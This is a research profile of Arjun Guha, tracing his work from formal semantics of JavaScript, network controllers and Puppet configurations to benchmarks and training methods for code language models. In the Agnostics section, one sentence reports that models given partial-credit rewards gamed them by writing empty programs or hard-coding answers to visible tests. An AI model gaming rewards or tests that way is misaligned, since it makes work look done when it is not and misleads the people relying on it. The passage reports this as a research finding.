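# Arjun Guha: from programming languages research to code language models and interpretability

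## Who is Arjun Guha, and what did his doctoral work on JavaScript establish?

Arjun Guha is a computer scientist and associate professor at Northeastern University's Khoury College of Computer Sciences, whose biography of him still gave that rank in September 2026. According to his own page there, he is also Area Chair for Software and a member of the Programming Research Laboratory. His field is programming languages, which includes defining languages exactly and checking what programs will do before anyone runs them. He first became known for work on JavaScript, the language of web pages, then worked on verified software for computer networks, and now studies large language models that write code.

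Guha earned a BA at Grinnell College in Iowa in 2006 and a PhD at Brown University in 2012. The UMass Amherst catalog also lists a 2008 master's degree from Brown. According to his former Brown page, Shriram Krishnamurthi was his adviser, and he spent the year after his PhD as a postdoc in Nate Foster's group at Cornell. He joined the University of Massachusetts Amherst as an assistant professor in 2013 and became an associate professor in 2019. He moved to Northeastern in 2020, according to Khoury College's *Khoury welcomes new faculty hires for 2020-21* (22 May 2020). A profile from the programming conference SPLASH (2024) also lists the games company Roblox as an affiliation, without giving a role, but his own page mentions Roblox only among the companies that have supported his research with gifts.

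### Semantics, desugaring and types

Proving something about a program requires an exact account of what the program does. An operational semantics provides this as a set of precise rules for what happens at each step when a program runs. For example, one rule might rewrite `if (true) { A } else { B }` to `A`, and a run is then a chain of rewrites that ends in a value. Proofs about a language tend to need a case for every rule, so a language with hundreds of rules is hard to reason about. The usual remedy is desugaring, which translates a program in the full language into an equivalent program in a much smaller core language, so that the proofs only have to deal with the core.

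A type system is a set of rules, checked before a program runs, that prevent certain errors by tracking what kind of value each expression has. It is trustworthy when someone has proved it sound, meaning that those errors cannot occur in any program that passes the check. That proof requires an operational semantics.

In 2010, JavaScript was hard to reason about precisely. Its official standard was 200 pages of prose and pseudocode. Sergio Maffeis, John Mitchell and Ankur Taly had turned the standard into a formal semantics in 2008, but their semantics was 30 pages long and kept the standard's complications.

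JavaScript had no classes. Instead, an object inherits fields from another object, its prototype, and a running program can add, change or delete fields at will. Arrays are objects too, so if a program deletes the last element of a four-element array, the array's length stays at four, and a loop that adds up the elements produces `NaN`, "not a number".

In JavaScript, the value of the keyword `this` depends on how a function is called, unlike in Java, where it means the object a method belongs to. In `obj.setX(10)`, `this` is `obj`. If the programmer copies the same function into a variable `f` and calls `f(90)`, `this` becomes `window`, the browser's global object, and the call creates a new global field and leaves `obj` unchanged.

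The JavaScript standard explained variables through "scope objects", ordinary objects linked in a chain, and a statement called `with` let a program add any object to the front of that chain. It was therefore unclear whether JavaScript had lexical scope, which would let a reader tell from the text alone which variable a name refers to.

### A small core for a large language

Guha, Claudiu Saftoiu and Krishnamurthi answered this in a 2010 paper for ECOOP, the European object-oriented programming conference. *The Essence of JavaScript* (corrected 2015) defines λJS, a core calculus that fits on three pages and has functions, objects, mutable memory cells, a few control operators and some primitive operations. The only JavaScript feature they left out entirely is `eval`, which runs a string as code.

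Field lookup shows how the rules work. If an object has the requested field, the lookup becomes the field's value. If it lacks the field but has a prototype, the lookup becomes the same lookup on the prototype. If it has neither, the result is the special value `undefined`, with no error. The paper's example has three objects:

```
animal = { "length": 13, "width": 7 }
dog    = { "__proto__": animal, "barks": true }
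lab    = { "__proto__": dog, "length": 2 }
```

Asking for the width of `lab` takes three steps:

```
lab["width"]
→ dog["width"]       lab lacks "width"; its prototype is dog
→ animal["width"]    dog lacks "width"; its prototype is animal
→ 7                  animal has "width"
```

(The full calculus keeps objects in memory cells, so each climb also fetches the prototype from its cell.) Looking up `lab["length"]` immediately returns 2, without climbing. Assignment does not climb either, so after `dog["width"] = 19`, the width of `animal` is still 7. But `lab` now inherits 19, because the lookup stops at `dog` before reaching `animal`.

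The translation, called desugaring, handles most of JavaScript's strangeness. It turns `this` into an ordinary first argument, so that `obj.setX(10)` passes `obj` and `f(90)` passes `window`. Local variables become plain definitions at the top of their function, and global variables become fields of `window`. A `with` statement becomes an explicit test that uses the object's field `x` if it has one and the variable `x` otherwise. Even `x + y`, for which the standard gives a 15-step algorithm, becomes type tests and method calls around four primitives (adding numbers, joining strings, converting numbers to strings, and converting strings to numbers). The remaining core language clearly has lexical scope. This is arguably the paper's most useful result, because it let researchers apply proof techniques to JavaScript that they had long used on tidier languages.

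Guha and colleagues claim that every JavaScript program can be translated into λJS, and that running the translation gives the same answer as running the original. They did not try to prove either claim, because a proof would need a formal definition of what JavaScript does, and that was what was in dispute. Instead, they wrote an interpreter for λJS in about 100 lines and tested the translation on some 5,000 lines of tests from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. They ran each test both through the translation and directly on the JavaScript engines in Firefox and Chrome and on Rhino, an engine written in Java. The outputs matched exactly on the entire set.

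That is good evidence, with some limits. Guha and his coauthors dropped tests that used `eval`, Firefox's own extensions or library details such as regular expressions. The remaining tests had about 500 variable declarations but only about 15 `with` blocks. When a participant on the JavaScript standards mailing list called formalization subtle and time-consuming, Guha replied in *Specification Language* that "two of us formalized, implemented, and tested that paper in a month", but admitted that they had not matched the whole specification.

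### How a type error exposed a security hole

The last part of the paper applies the calculus to a security problem. Web pages often include small third-party programs, called widgets, such as advertisements or weather displays. Suppose a site wants to stop a widget from contacting a server through `XMLHttpRequest`, a field of the global object. The obvious defence is to replace every field access in the widget with a call to a guard, `lookup`, which returns `undefined` if the field's name is "XMLHttpRequest" and performs the access otherwise.

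To prove that the guard works, Guha and colleagues built a deliberately crude type system. Its first version has one type, **JS**, and no rule for field access, so any program that reads a field fails the check, and every program that passes is trivially safe. They then added a second type, **NotXHR**, for expressions that provably never evaluate to the forbidden string, and two rules. The first permits a field access when the field's name has type **NotXHR**. The second gives `x` type **NotXHR** in the branch where a test of whether `x` equals "XMLHttpRequest" fails. Joining two strings yields only type **JS**, so a widget cannot build the forbidden name from harmless pieces and have it accepted as safe. The soundness proof takes the standard form, showing that a well-typed program is not about to make the forbidden access and that each step of its run leaves it well typed.

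This settles the matter for λJS, but a real guard has to be written in JavaScript. When Guha and his coauthors wrote the same function in JavaScript, desugared it and ran the type checker, the check failed because the function had a real flaw. JavaScript converts field names to strings, and if the name is an object, the conversion calls the object's `toString` method. An attacker can pass an object whose `toString` returns "XMLHttpRequest". The object is not equal to the forbidden string, so the guard allows the lookup, and the conversion then produces the forbidden name.

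The repaired version, `safeLookup`, still refuses the forbidden name, but it also uses `typeof` to check that the name is a string before performing the access. It returns `undefined` for any other type, so an object with a doctored `toString` is rejected before it can be converted to a string.

The type system needs a further extension to accept this code, which the paper outlines but does not work through. This gap hardly weakens the demonstration, because the bug was in three lines that look correct to almost any reader, and it showed up only once desugaring had made the hidden method call visible.

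### The dissertation and the ADsafe proof

A type system with two purpose-built types is of no use for ordinary programs. In his dissertation, *Semantics and Types for Safe Web Programming*, Guha (2012) set out to show that a practical type system can handle JavaScript written without a type checker in mind. Such programs are hard to type-check because they test and change the types of their variables as they run. For example, a function may receive either a number or nothing, test for `undefined`, and set a default of 0. From that line on the variable always holds a number, but a conventional type checker cannot infer this. Guha therefore combined the type system with a dataflow analysis, which follows the possible paths through a function and narrows each variable's type along the way.

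The hardest test of these ideas was ADsafe, Douglas Crockford's system for running untrusted advertisements inside a web page. Like other web sandboxes, it combines a static checker with a runtime library. The checker, JSLint, rejects widgets that use dangerous features, and the 1,800-line library, `adsafe.js`, controls the widget's access to the browser. *ADsafety*, a conference paper by Politz, Eliopoulos, Guha and Krishnamurthi, first reported the verification of ADsafe. *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes* (Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi, 2014) gives the fullest account.

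They had to rule out leaked references to page elements. Browsers represent a page as a tree of elements, and from any element a program can reach `window`, and through it the network, the user's location and everything else. ADsafe therefore gives widgets only wrapped elements. The verification expresses this policy as a type, **Untrusted**, which covers every value a widget may hold: numbers, strings, objects without certain forbidden fields, and functions over such values. A raw page element has a different type. Every function the library exposes to widgets must accept any **Untrusted** arguments and return an **Untrusted** result. If the whole library passes the type checker under these conditions, none of its functions can give a widget a raw element. The check takes about 20 seconds.

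Crockford had helped to draw up four properties that would count as safety. They fared differently:

| Intended property | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Widgets cannot load new code while running | Proof |
| Widgets cannot obtain direct references to page elements | Proof |
| Widgets cannot affect the page outside their own part of it | No proof |
| Widgets on the same page cannot communicate | False |

The third property depends partly on JSLint's checks of a widget's HTML, which the researchers did not model. The fourth did not hold. A type error led the researchers to a function that let a widget tamper with objects shared by the whole page. They reported it and Crockford fixed it, but he then pointed out a simpler way for widgets to share data, which is to attach it to a built-in method that other widgets also see. No fix to that function would prevent this, and he withdrew the claim.

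Other type errors exposed security holes. JSLint let a widget write the private field name `__nodes__` in quotation marks, so the widget could forge a wrapped element and trick the library into handing over a real one. The `toString` trick also worked on style settings. The library checked that a setting contained no web address, but an attacker could supply an object that returned a harmless string during the check and a malicious address when the browser used it. In Firefox, this let the attacker run arbitrary code. The repair added a string check that 18 functions now call. The type checker also flagged holes that other researchers had found in older versions. Crockford, who had offered a plate of shrimp to anyone who broke ADsafe, bought Politz and Guha all seven shrimp dishes on a restaurant's menu.

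In *Reclaiming Security for Web Programmers*, a talk abstract from his time at UMass Amherst, Guha calls this the first verification of an existing, third-party web sandbox. He also warns that "attackers attack implementations, not theorems", and the proof has weaknesses of that kind. It assumes that the host page does not modify JavaScript's built-in prototypes, but Politz and colleagues concede that many pages do. It also relies on about 500 lines of hand-written types for the browser's own functions. The evidence linking JSLint to the **Untrusted** type comes from tests, although a site could avoid relying on them by using the type checker instead of JSLint.

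The researchers also had to add 322 annotations to the library and rewrite some of its checks in a form their type system could handle. The system still could not check 11 of the 1,800 lines. Some of those lines make up `reject_name`, the function that decides which field names are forbidden, and much of the remaining code depends on that function being correct.

### Errors in λJS, and what others made of it

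In the 2010 paper, Guha and his coauthors wrongly stated that a well-formed λJS program never gets stuck, meaning that either it has finished or some rule applies. They had tested this claim with a tool called PLT Redex but had not proved it. In April 2011 they added two missing rules after David Van Horn found a counterexample, a jump whose argument is itself a jump to somewhere else. No rule covered the inner jump, so the program got stuck. In JavaScript itself, `break` and `return` are statements and cannot nest in this way, which is probably why 5,000 lines of tests had not exposed the problem. The remaining entries in the revision log, up to October 2015, concern typesetting. Brown PLT, the group's programming languages lab, also released a version of λJS for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

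Other researchers took up λJS mainly because it was small. *Pushdown Abstractions of JavaScript* (2011) derives an abstract machine for program analysis directly from λJS and cites the language's small size as the reason for using it. Politz and colleagues list other verification tools that outside groups based on λJS, including work by the team behind F*, a language for writing verified programs.

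People building large-scale analyzers were less satisfied. *SAFE*, which presents one such framework, describes λJS as well suited to proofs but notes the extra work of mapping results back to the original JavaScript. *JSAI* (2014), which presents another analyzer, criticizes λJS more harshly as too low-level, with a translation that bloats the code and loses structure that a precise analysis needs. The 2010 paper contains an example of this bloat, in which the few lines of `safeLookup` desugar into about 200 lines of λJS. But Guha and his co-authors had designed the calculus to keep proofs short, and a bulky translation does little to hinder that.

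λJS modeled an edition of the JavaScript standard that was already on its way out. The Brown group wrote a successor, S5, for the stricter part of the next edition, and *A Tested Semantics for Getters, Setters, and Eval in JavaScript* extends the method to `eval`, the feature that the first calculus had left out. Three years after Guha's doctorate, Park, Stefanescu and Rosu (2015) compared the existing formal accounts of JavaScript, S5 among them, and reported that they were all still incomplete and contained errors.

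## What did he work on at Cornell and UMass Amherst?

At Cornell, Guha applied the method behind λJS to computer networks, and at UMass Amherst he applied it to server configuration and cloud computing. In each case, he and his coauthors took a system whose behaviour was hard to define precisely, wrote a small, exact model of it, and used the model to prove or check something about real programs. He also did work in these years that didn't follow this method, on a performance study of WebAssembly and on programs for robots.

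### A network controller with a machine-checked proof

A traditional network contains many kinds of devices, each with its own software and control interface. Software-defined networking (SDN) replaces them with standard programmable switches and one central program, the controller, which gives each switch a table of rules. Each rule has a priority, a packet pattern, and a list of ports to send matching packets to. The switch applies the highest-priority rule that matches and sends any unmatched packet to the controller. In 2013 the most popular SDN platform was OpenFlow.

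*Machine-Verified Network Controllers* (Guha, Reitblatt and Foster, 2013) shows how even a simple policy can go wrong. To block SSH (remote logins), copy web requests to a logging machine, and deliver all other traffic, a controller sends a switch one rule for each task, with the blocking rule at high priority and the forwarding rule at low priority. But the switch may process these messages in any order. If the forwarding rule takes effect first, SSH traffic gets through until the blocking rule is in place. The controller can prevent this with barrier messages, which force a switch to finish processing everything it has already received, but several controllers of the time did not handle this problem.

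A pattern can also match more packets than intended. A switch ignores the port in a pattern unless the pattern also specifies an IP packet carrying TCP. SSH uses port 22, but a pattern that specifies only "destination port 22" matches every packet.

The OpenFlow 1.0 specification was 42 pages of prose and C definitions. Guha and his coauthors condensed its essentials into Featherweight OpenFlow, an operational semantics that fits on one page. They wrote it in the proof checker Coq. The model contains switches, a controller, and the links between them. Each rule describes one small step, such as a switch taking a packet from its input buffer and looking it up in its table. The buffers are unordered, so a switch may take any waiting packet or message next, and a proof about the model has to cover every reordering.

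Programmers do not write rule tables in this system. They use NetCore, an existing language in which a program is a function from packets to packets. In simplified notation, the whole policy above is one line:

```
restrict (deliver + (webRequest => logger)) by (not ssh)
```

A compiler turns the program into a table for each switch, and a run-time system installs the tables, using barriers where needed. Guha and colleagues proved one theorem about the compiler and another about the run-time system. For the compiler, they proved that the compiled table treats a packet exactly as the program does, for every NetCore program, switch, port and packet.

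The run-time theorem relates two descriptions of a whole network with many packets in flight. In the simple one, packets move from switch to switch in single steps, as the program specifies. In the detailed one, they pass through the buffers and queues of Featherweight OpenFlow, and sometimes through the controller. The theorem establishes a weak bisimulation between the two, which means that whenever a switch processes a packet in one description, the same event can occur in the other, possibly with additional internal steps. A programmer who can see that the one-line program blocks SSH therefore knows that no reordering of messages will let SSH through.

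The guarantee holds only if the controller eventually handles every message, which requires that neither it nor its links to the switches fail. The model has no packet loss and gives switches tables of unlimited size, while real tables fill up. It also leaves out changes to the network itself. When the researchers ran a NetCore controller for a month on a home network where devices came and went, they had to pair the verified compiler with an unverified run-time system. Even the main system has about 1,600 lines of supporting code outside the 12,000 lines of Coq.

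The verified controller handled 9,437 messages a second in a stress test, compared with 26,022 for the group's earlier unverified version and 6,150 for POX, a popular controller written in Python. The researchers said it was slower than the unverified version because its message library was less mature and because OCaml, the language that Coq's output runs in, had weaker multicore support.

The project also exposed bugs in the original NetCore compiler and two other systems, Nettle and PANE, which all mishandled patterns. For example, a NetCore program meant to forward packets from one IP address forwarded all traffic. Guha was a coauthor of PANE, and part of its compiler already had a Coq formalization. But that proof used a model of rule tables that left out these subtleties of pattern handling, so it did not reveal the bugs. This is probably the best argument for the trouble the group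 took over Featherweight OpenFlow, because a machine-checked proof can't rule out bugs in behavior that its model omits.

After leaving Cornell, Guha kept working with Foster. His paper list at UMass Amherst includes *NetKAT* (2014), on the semantic foundations of networks, which he wrote with Carolyn Jane Anderson, Dexter Kozen, David Walker and others. It also includes a 2015 paper on a fast compiler for NetKAT, which he wrote with Steffen Smolka and Spiridon Eliopoulos.

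### Rehearsal and the order of configuration steps

Puppet is a language for configuring servers. An administrator lists resources, such as software packages, files and user accounts, and Puppet brings the machine into the described state. Puppet may apply the resources in any order, regardless of how they are listed, unless the configuration states a dependency. A configuration with a missing dependency can therefore work in testing and fail in production.

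Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha (2015), in *Rehearsal*, built a tool that finds such errors without running the configuration. They presented it in 2016 at PLDI, a major programming languages conference. One of their examples installs the Apache web server and replaces its default settings file:

```
package { "apache2": ensure => present }
file { "/etc/apache2/sites-available/000-default.conf":
       content => "my site" }
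```

Rehearsal first turns a configuration into a graph, with resources as nodes and dependencies as arrows. This one has two nodes and no arrow. It then translates each resource into a program in FS, a tiny language that can create directories, create, copy and delete files, test what is at a path, and branch. FS has no loops, so every program ends. In simplified form, with `conf` standing for the full path of the settings file, the two programs are:

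```
package:  mkdir(/etc/apache2)
          mkdir(/etc/apache2/sites-available)
          creat(conf, "default settings")

file:     if conf exists, rm(conf)
          creat(conf, "my site")
```

(The real package has more than 200 files, and Rehearsal gets the list from the operating system's package tools.) On a machine without Apache, if the package is installed first, the second program replaces the default settings and the machine ends up with "my site". If Puppet tries to create the file first, `creat` fails because the directory does not exist yet, and the result is an error. Puppet permits both orders, so the configuration is nondeterministic. Adding a line that says the file depends on the package fixes this by allowing only the first order.

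To find such cases, Rehearsal writes the effect of the permitted orders as logical formulas, whose variables describe what is at each path before and after, and whether an error has occurred. It then uses Z3, a solver for such formulas, to check whether there is a starting state from which two permitted orders end differently. Any such state is a counterexample. If none exists, every permitted order gives the same result from every starting state. That result may be an error, since determinism only requires success and failure to be predictable.

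Whether a directory is empty can depend on files that the configuration never mentions, so a formula limited to the mentioned paths would miss some counterexamples. Rehearsal therefore adds an invented file to each directory that a program tests for emptiness or tries to remove. Shambaugh and colleagues proved that, with this addition, the check is sound and complete for their model, meaning that it catches every nondeterministic configuration and raises no false alarms.

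The main practical obstacle is that *n* unordered resources can run in *n*! orders. If two resources commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, the tool can often skip many of these orders. The textbook test for this requires that neither resource write to anything the other reads or writes. Packages almost always fail it, because they create shared directories such as `/usr/bin` when these are missing. Rehearsal's test allows two resources to make sure the same directory exists, because repeating that step is harmless. The tool also drops resources that cannot affect the outcome and ignores files that only one resource touches. With all these reductions, each of the 13 configurations in the evaluation finished in under two seconds, whereas four ran for more than ten minutes without the commutativity test.

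Those 13 configurations came from GitHub and Puppet's public module repository. Six had determinism bugs, one of them previously unknown. Several lacked a dependency between a package and its settings file, as in the Apache example, and one lacked a dependency between a user account and its SSH keys. The researchers fixed each one and used Rehearsal to confirm that the fixed versions were deterministic.

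Six out of 13 is a poor estimate of how common such bugs are, because the sample is small and the researchers deliberately chose configurations without embedded shell scripts, which Rehearsal cannot model. The tool can also miss files that a package creates through a script during installation. It focuses on the stage when Puppet carries out a configuration. *μPuppet* (2016) complements it by studying the earlier stage, when Puppet compiles the configuration.

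Rehearsal also checks that applying a configuration twice has the same effect as applying it once, since Puppet reapplies configurations periodically. Determinism makes this check easy, because when every order is equivalent, Rehearsal can compare one run with two in a row using any order. A configuration that copies a file and then deletes the original fails, because the second run has nothing to copy.

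### Browsers and the cloud

Guha also returned to JavaScript. A browser runs a page's code on a single thread, so if a student's program in an online editor loops forever, the page can't respond to a click on "stop". *Putting in All the Stops* (Baxter, Nigam and colleagues, 2018) presents Stopify, a compiler from JavaScript to JavaScript that solves this problem. It rewrites each function so that it can save its position and local variables, give control back to the browser, and later resume. Stopify can also process the output of the many other languages that compile to JavaScript. The team, which included Krishnamurthi and Joe Politz from Guha's time at Brown, applied it to ten languages, nine of which needed only trivial changes to their compilers or none.

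The slowdown varied widely across 147 benchmarks. Python programs typically ran 1.7 to 3.8 times slower, depending on the browser, and Scala programs 12 to 24 times slower. For programs written in JavaScript itself, a large part of the slowdown came from guarding against the language's hidden method calls, which had caused the security holes in the earlier work. Even `x - 1` can call a method that never returns. Baxter and colleagues found that most compilers never produce code that depends on such calls, so Stopify lets a compiler's author switch the guards off.

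WebAssembly is a low-level language that browsers run alongside JavaScript, designed as a target for compilers from languages such as C. Its designers had reported speeds close to native code on 24 scientific routines of about 100 lines each. To test full applications, which expect files and processes that a browser does not provide, Jangda, Powers and colleagues (2019) built a Unix-like layer inside the browser for *Not So Fast*. They then ran SPEC CPU, a standard suite of large programs. In the browsers of 2019, WebAssembly took on average 1.45 times as long as native code in Firefox and 1.55 times as long in Chrome. Some of the slowdown came from missing optimizations that browser makers could add, and some came from WebAssembly's design, which requires run-time safety checks. Emery Berger, also at UMass Amherst, was a coauthor.

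*Formal Foundations of Serverless Computing* (Jangda, Pinckney and colleagues, 2019) uses the same modelling method. In serverless computing, a programmer uploads a function and the cloud provider decides when and where to run it. The paper begins with the example of a bank that keeps its balances in a global variable. The code looks correct, but the platform shuts down idle copies of the function without warning, which erases their balances. Under load, it starts several copies, each with its own balances. After a suspected failure, it may run a request again and so make the same transfer twice.

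Their operational semantics for such platforms takes half a page. The main theorem gives a condition under which programmers can ignore all this and reason as if the platform ran one request at a time. Programmers must define which of the function's states are equivalent, so that equivalent states always give the same responses and the function always finishes in a state equivalent to its initial one. A function that caches correct passwords meets the condition, as long as passwords never change, because the cache affects only speed. The bank function does not, because every deposit changes later responses. The proof is a weak bisimulation, like the one for the network controller. Programmers have to check the condition themselves, and Jangda and colleagues left tools for that to future work. Yuriy Brun was the third author and Guha the fourth, and the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award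 at the OOPSLA conference.

### Robot programs that a machine repairs or writes

With Joydeep Biswas and Jarrett Holtz, Guha used solvers to change programs as well as check them. A soccer robot's program switches between states such as "go to the ball" and "kick", and the switches depend on numerical parameters that need readjusting for each new field or robot. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) describes a tool that needs a person only to mark a few moments when the robot was in the wrong state and name the right one. The tool takes the code that chose the state, fills in the sensor readings from that moment, and leaves the parameters as unknowns. A solver then looks for the smallest changes to the parameters that satisfy as many corrections as possible. In a worked example, the robot keeps approaching the ball when it should kick, and raising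 one distance limit from 80 to 80.5 fixes the error.

In simulation, the repair raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 89% and took 10 milliseconds. An exhaustive search reached the same rate after 1,300 hours of processor time. On a real robot, five corrections raised the success rate from about 25% to about 85%. A more complex program that the group had tuned for the RoboCup 2017 competition reached about 75%, but it also handled special cases that the test did not include, so the comparison somewhat favors the repaired program. Holtz and colleagues relate their method to Tortoise, an earlier system by Aaron Weiss, Guha and Brun that updates a server's configuration to include fixes an administrator makes at the command line.

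Repair of this kind adjusts numbers in a program that a person has written. *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) presents a method that generates the decision-making program itself from examples of the desired behaviour. The method uses physical dimensions to narrow the search, ruling out programs that, for example, compare a distance with a speed. It needed about a hundredth as many examples as a comparable neural network. It also produced readable code, which people could repair with a few corrections when moving it from simulation to a real robot.

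This was an early step towards machine-written programs, although the method searched for programs in a small special-purpose language and did not use a language model. By 2024, Guha and Biswas were using language models for the same purpose, in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*.

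## How did he come to study language models that write code, and what has he found?

A code LLM is a large language model trained to write or edit programs. In a 2025 talk at the trading firm Jane Street, *How Language Models Model Programming Languages and How Programmers Model Language Models*, Guha said he had been "in the weeds with code LLMs" for about five years. He traced his group's first benchmark to the summer of 2022, after GitHub released its coding assistant Copilot but before ChatGPT came out. AI companies were then training models on many programming languages but testing them almost entirely on Python.

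The usual test was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI had published with Codex, the model behind Copilot. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a comment describing what it should do, and writes the rest. Hidden tests then check the code. The score, pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. A model's output is partly random, so researchers estimate pass@1 by generating many solutions to each problem and averaging the results.

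### A benchmark for 19 languages

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) extended HumanEval to 18 more languages. Federico Cassano, then a student at Northeastern, and his colleagues translated the problems automatically with 18 small compilers, most under 200 lines long. A full compiler has to handle everything a language can express, but these handle only a function's first line, comment, tests and, where the target language needs them, type annotations. They skip the function's body because the model has to write it.

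One problem asks for the number of vowels in a word. In shortened form, the Python version is:

```
def vowels_count(s):
    """Count the vowels in s. Here y is a vowel too,
    but only at the end of a word."""

assert vowels_count("key") == 2
```

In OCaml, which the group added later, it becomes:

```
(* Count the vowels in s. Here y is a vowel too,
   but only at the end of a word. *)
let vowels_count (s : string) : int =

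let () = assert (vowels_count "key" = 2)
```

The prompt includes everything except the test. The Python version has no type annotations, but the test shows that the function takes a string and returns an integer. Guha said that many models failed this problem because their code counted the usual vowels but didn't apply the special rule for *y*.

Other translations need more care. If a Python value can be either a number or nothing, the number 5 has to become `Some(5)` in Rust. Perl has no Boolean values, so "return True" in a comment becomes "return 1".

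In 2022, Codex scored 45.9% on Python and slightly higher on JavaScript, a difference that could be due to chance. It also scored above 40% on eight other languages, including Lua, which accounted for only 0.2% of GitHub activity. Whether a language had static types made no overall difference to its scores.

In an interview that Podcast Addict lists as *Timing's not Everything* (2025), Guha said the MultiPL-E project had needed "students who were all interested in their own weird programming languages". By the time of the Jane Street talk, he considered the benchmark saturated because the best models were scoring close to 90% and about 10% of the problems were faulty. Researchers still build on the idea. *PolyCodeEval* (2026), which cites MultiPL-E, tests models in several languages on tasks ranging from single functions to whole repositories.

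### Do predicted types pass the type checker?

A study with Ming-Ho Yee connects this work to Guha's earlier research on types for JavaScript. TypeScript extends JavaScript with optional type annotations, but converting old code to it is slow. Airbnb's engineers took more than two years to annotate six million lines. Researchers had trained models to predict the annotations and measured their accuracy by how often the predictions matched what programmers had written.

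Yee and Guha (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, argued that accuracy is misleading. A single wrong annotation can make a whole package fail the type checker. On the other hand, the type `any` usually passes, because it permits every value, but for the same reason it tells a programmer nothing. They built a tool that inserts a model's predictions into a JavaScript program and runs the TypeScript checker on the result. They tried it with three models on 513 widely used packages:

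| Model | Packages that pass | Files that pass | Uninformative types in passing files | Match with human-written types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTyper | 21% | 43% | about 60% | 32% |
| LambdaNet | 9% | 25% | about 25% | 42% |
| InCoder | 19% | 69% | about 40% | 27% |

LambdaNet matched human-written types most often but did worst at passing the type checker, which supports the argument well. InCoder, the only general-purpose code LLM of the three, had the highest share of files that passed. But Yee and Guha used it to predict only the types of function parameters, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake.

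### Two ways to improve models on rare languages

Low-resource programming languages have little public code to train models on. The Stack, a public collection of code from GitHub, contains 64 GB of Python but only about 1 GB of OCaml.

Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, first tried two simple ways to improve StarCoderBase, an open code LLM. Further training on existing code barely helped with OCaml and Racket and made the model worse at Lua. Training it on examples it wrote itself also failed because the examples were poor. Four of five sample functions in Racket had bugs.

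Their own method, MultiPL-T, which they published at OOPSLA in 2024, carries training data over from Python in four steps:

1. The researchers started with 22 million Python functions from The Stack and kept about 432,000 that had a descriptive comment, looked finished and passed a rough type check.
2. A code LLM wrote tests for each function. The researchers ran these on the original Python and kept the 133,168 functions whose tests covered at least 90% of their lines.
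3. The model translated each function into the new language 50 times, or 100 times for OCaml.
4. MultiPL-E's compilers translated the tests, and the researchers kept only the translations that passed.

The model's translations are unreliable, but most of the tests only compare two simple values, so an ordinary compiler can translate those tests correctly. After removing near-duplicates, the team had between 37,000 and 49,000 functions for each of five languages. Training on them raised the OCaml score of the 15-billion-parameter StarCoderBase from 6.9% to 19.9%. Although a much smaller model had produced the data, it also raised Code Llama 70B's OCaml score from 23.2% to 29.3%.

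The training data consisted of isolated functions, and the larger StarCoderBase may have adapted too closely to that format. On 14 new problems that involved existing types, helper functions or libraries, its OCaml score fell from 50.6% to 42.9%, though the other retrained models the researchers tested did as well as before or better. The researchers reported each model's best benchmark score during training, which probably overstates the gains a little.

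MultiPL-T needs a new compiler for each language, and it gets no data from a function unless at least one translation works. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) eliminates the need for these compilers by checking only a program's input and output. Its lead author, Aleksander Boruch-Gruszecki, worked with Guha at Northeastern.

In their example, a Python problem asks for a function `is_not_prime`, with tests such as `is_not_prime(10) == True`. An LLM rewrites this as a request for a complete program that reads an integer and prints "True" if it is not prime and "False" otherwise. The test becomes the input 10 paired with the output "True", which works for any language. To add a language, the researchers write a few lines specifying how to install and run it. OCaml and Fortran took them about an hour each.

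They then train the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes 32 programs for each problem, and each program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training makes a program more or less likely according to its advantage:

```
advantage = (reward - mean reward of the 32) / standard deviation of the 32 rewards
```

If 8 of the 32 programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each passing program then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each failing one about -0.6. If all 32 fail, the model has no differences to learn from, so it cannot improve if it never succeeds.

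For OCaml and Fortran, the researchers therefore gave some of a model's faulty programs to a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, and added o3's advice to the training prompts. A success rate of only 0.09% on the Fortran training problems was enough for learning to begin. They also tried giving partial credit, but the models tended to exploit it by writing empty programs or hard-coding the answers to visible tests.

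The table compares pass@1 before and after training for one model from each project. The Agnostics scores come from a new benchmark of 499 competition problems, which are far harder than MultiPL-E's, so the two columns are not comparable.

| Language | MultiPL-T, StarCoderBase 15B | Agnostics, Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9% → 19.9% | 1% → 7% |
| Racket | 11.8% → 21.0% | not tested |
| R | 10.2% → 17.3% | 10% → 15% |
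| Julia | 21.1% → 35.2% | 10% → 22% |
| Lua | 26.6% → 31.0% | 11% → 23% |
| Fortran | not tested | 0% → 15% |

The small model's Fortran result stands out because Qwen 3 32B, a model eight times its size, scored 1%, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 scored 6%. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues instead trained the small model to imitate Sonnet 4's Fortran solutions, it reached only 3%. Reinforcement learning did not help two even smaller models, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

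In the Jane Street talk, Guha questioned how much of such a gain reflects new knowledge. Training had raised another small model's OCaml score from 10% to 17%, but he achieved part of that improvement without any training. He used activation steering, which changes a model's internal values while it runs.

### Why beginners fail to get working code

Guha has studied how people use code LLMs with Carolyn Jane Anderson of Wellesley College, a coauthor of NetKAT, and Molly Feldman of Oberlin College. In early 2023 they recruited 120 students from Northeastern, Wellesley and Oberlin who had completed one introductory programming course. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

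Each student worked on 8 of 48 problems at the level of that course. The screen showed the first line of a function and some tests, but no English description to copy. The student wrote a description, Codex turned it into code, and the website ran the tests and showed the results. Students could then revise the description, try again or give up, but could not edit the code.

They struggled even though the website told them whether the code was correct. Ordinary use is harder because programmers have to judge that themselves. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this part of the task with 32 beginners and found that understanding the generated code was also a barrier.

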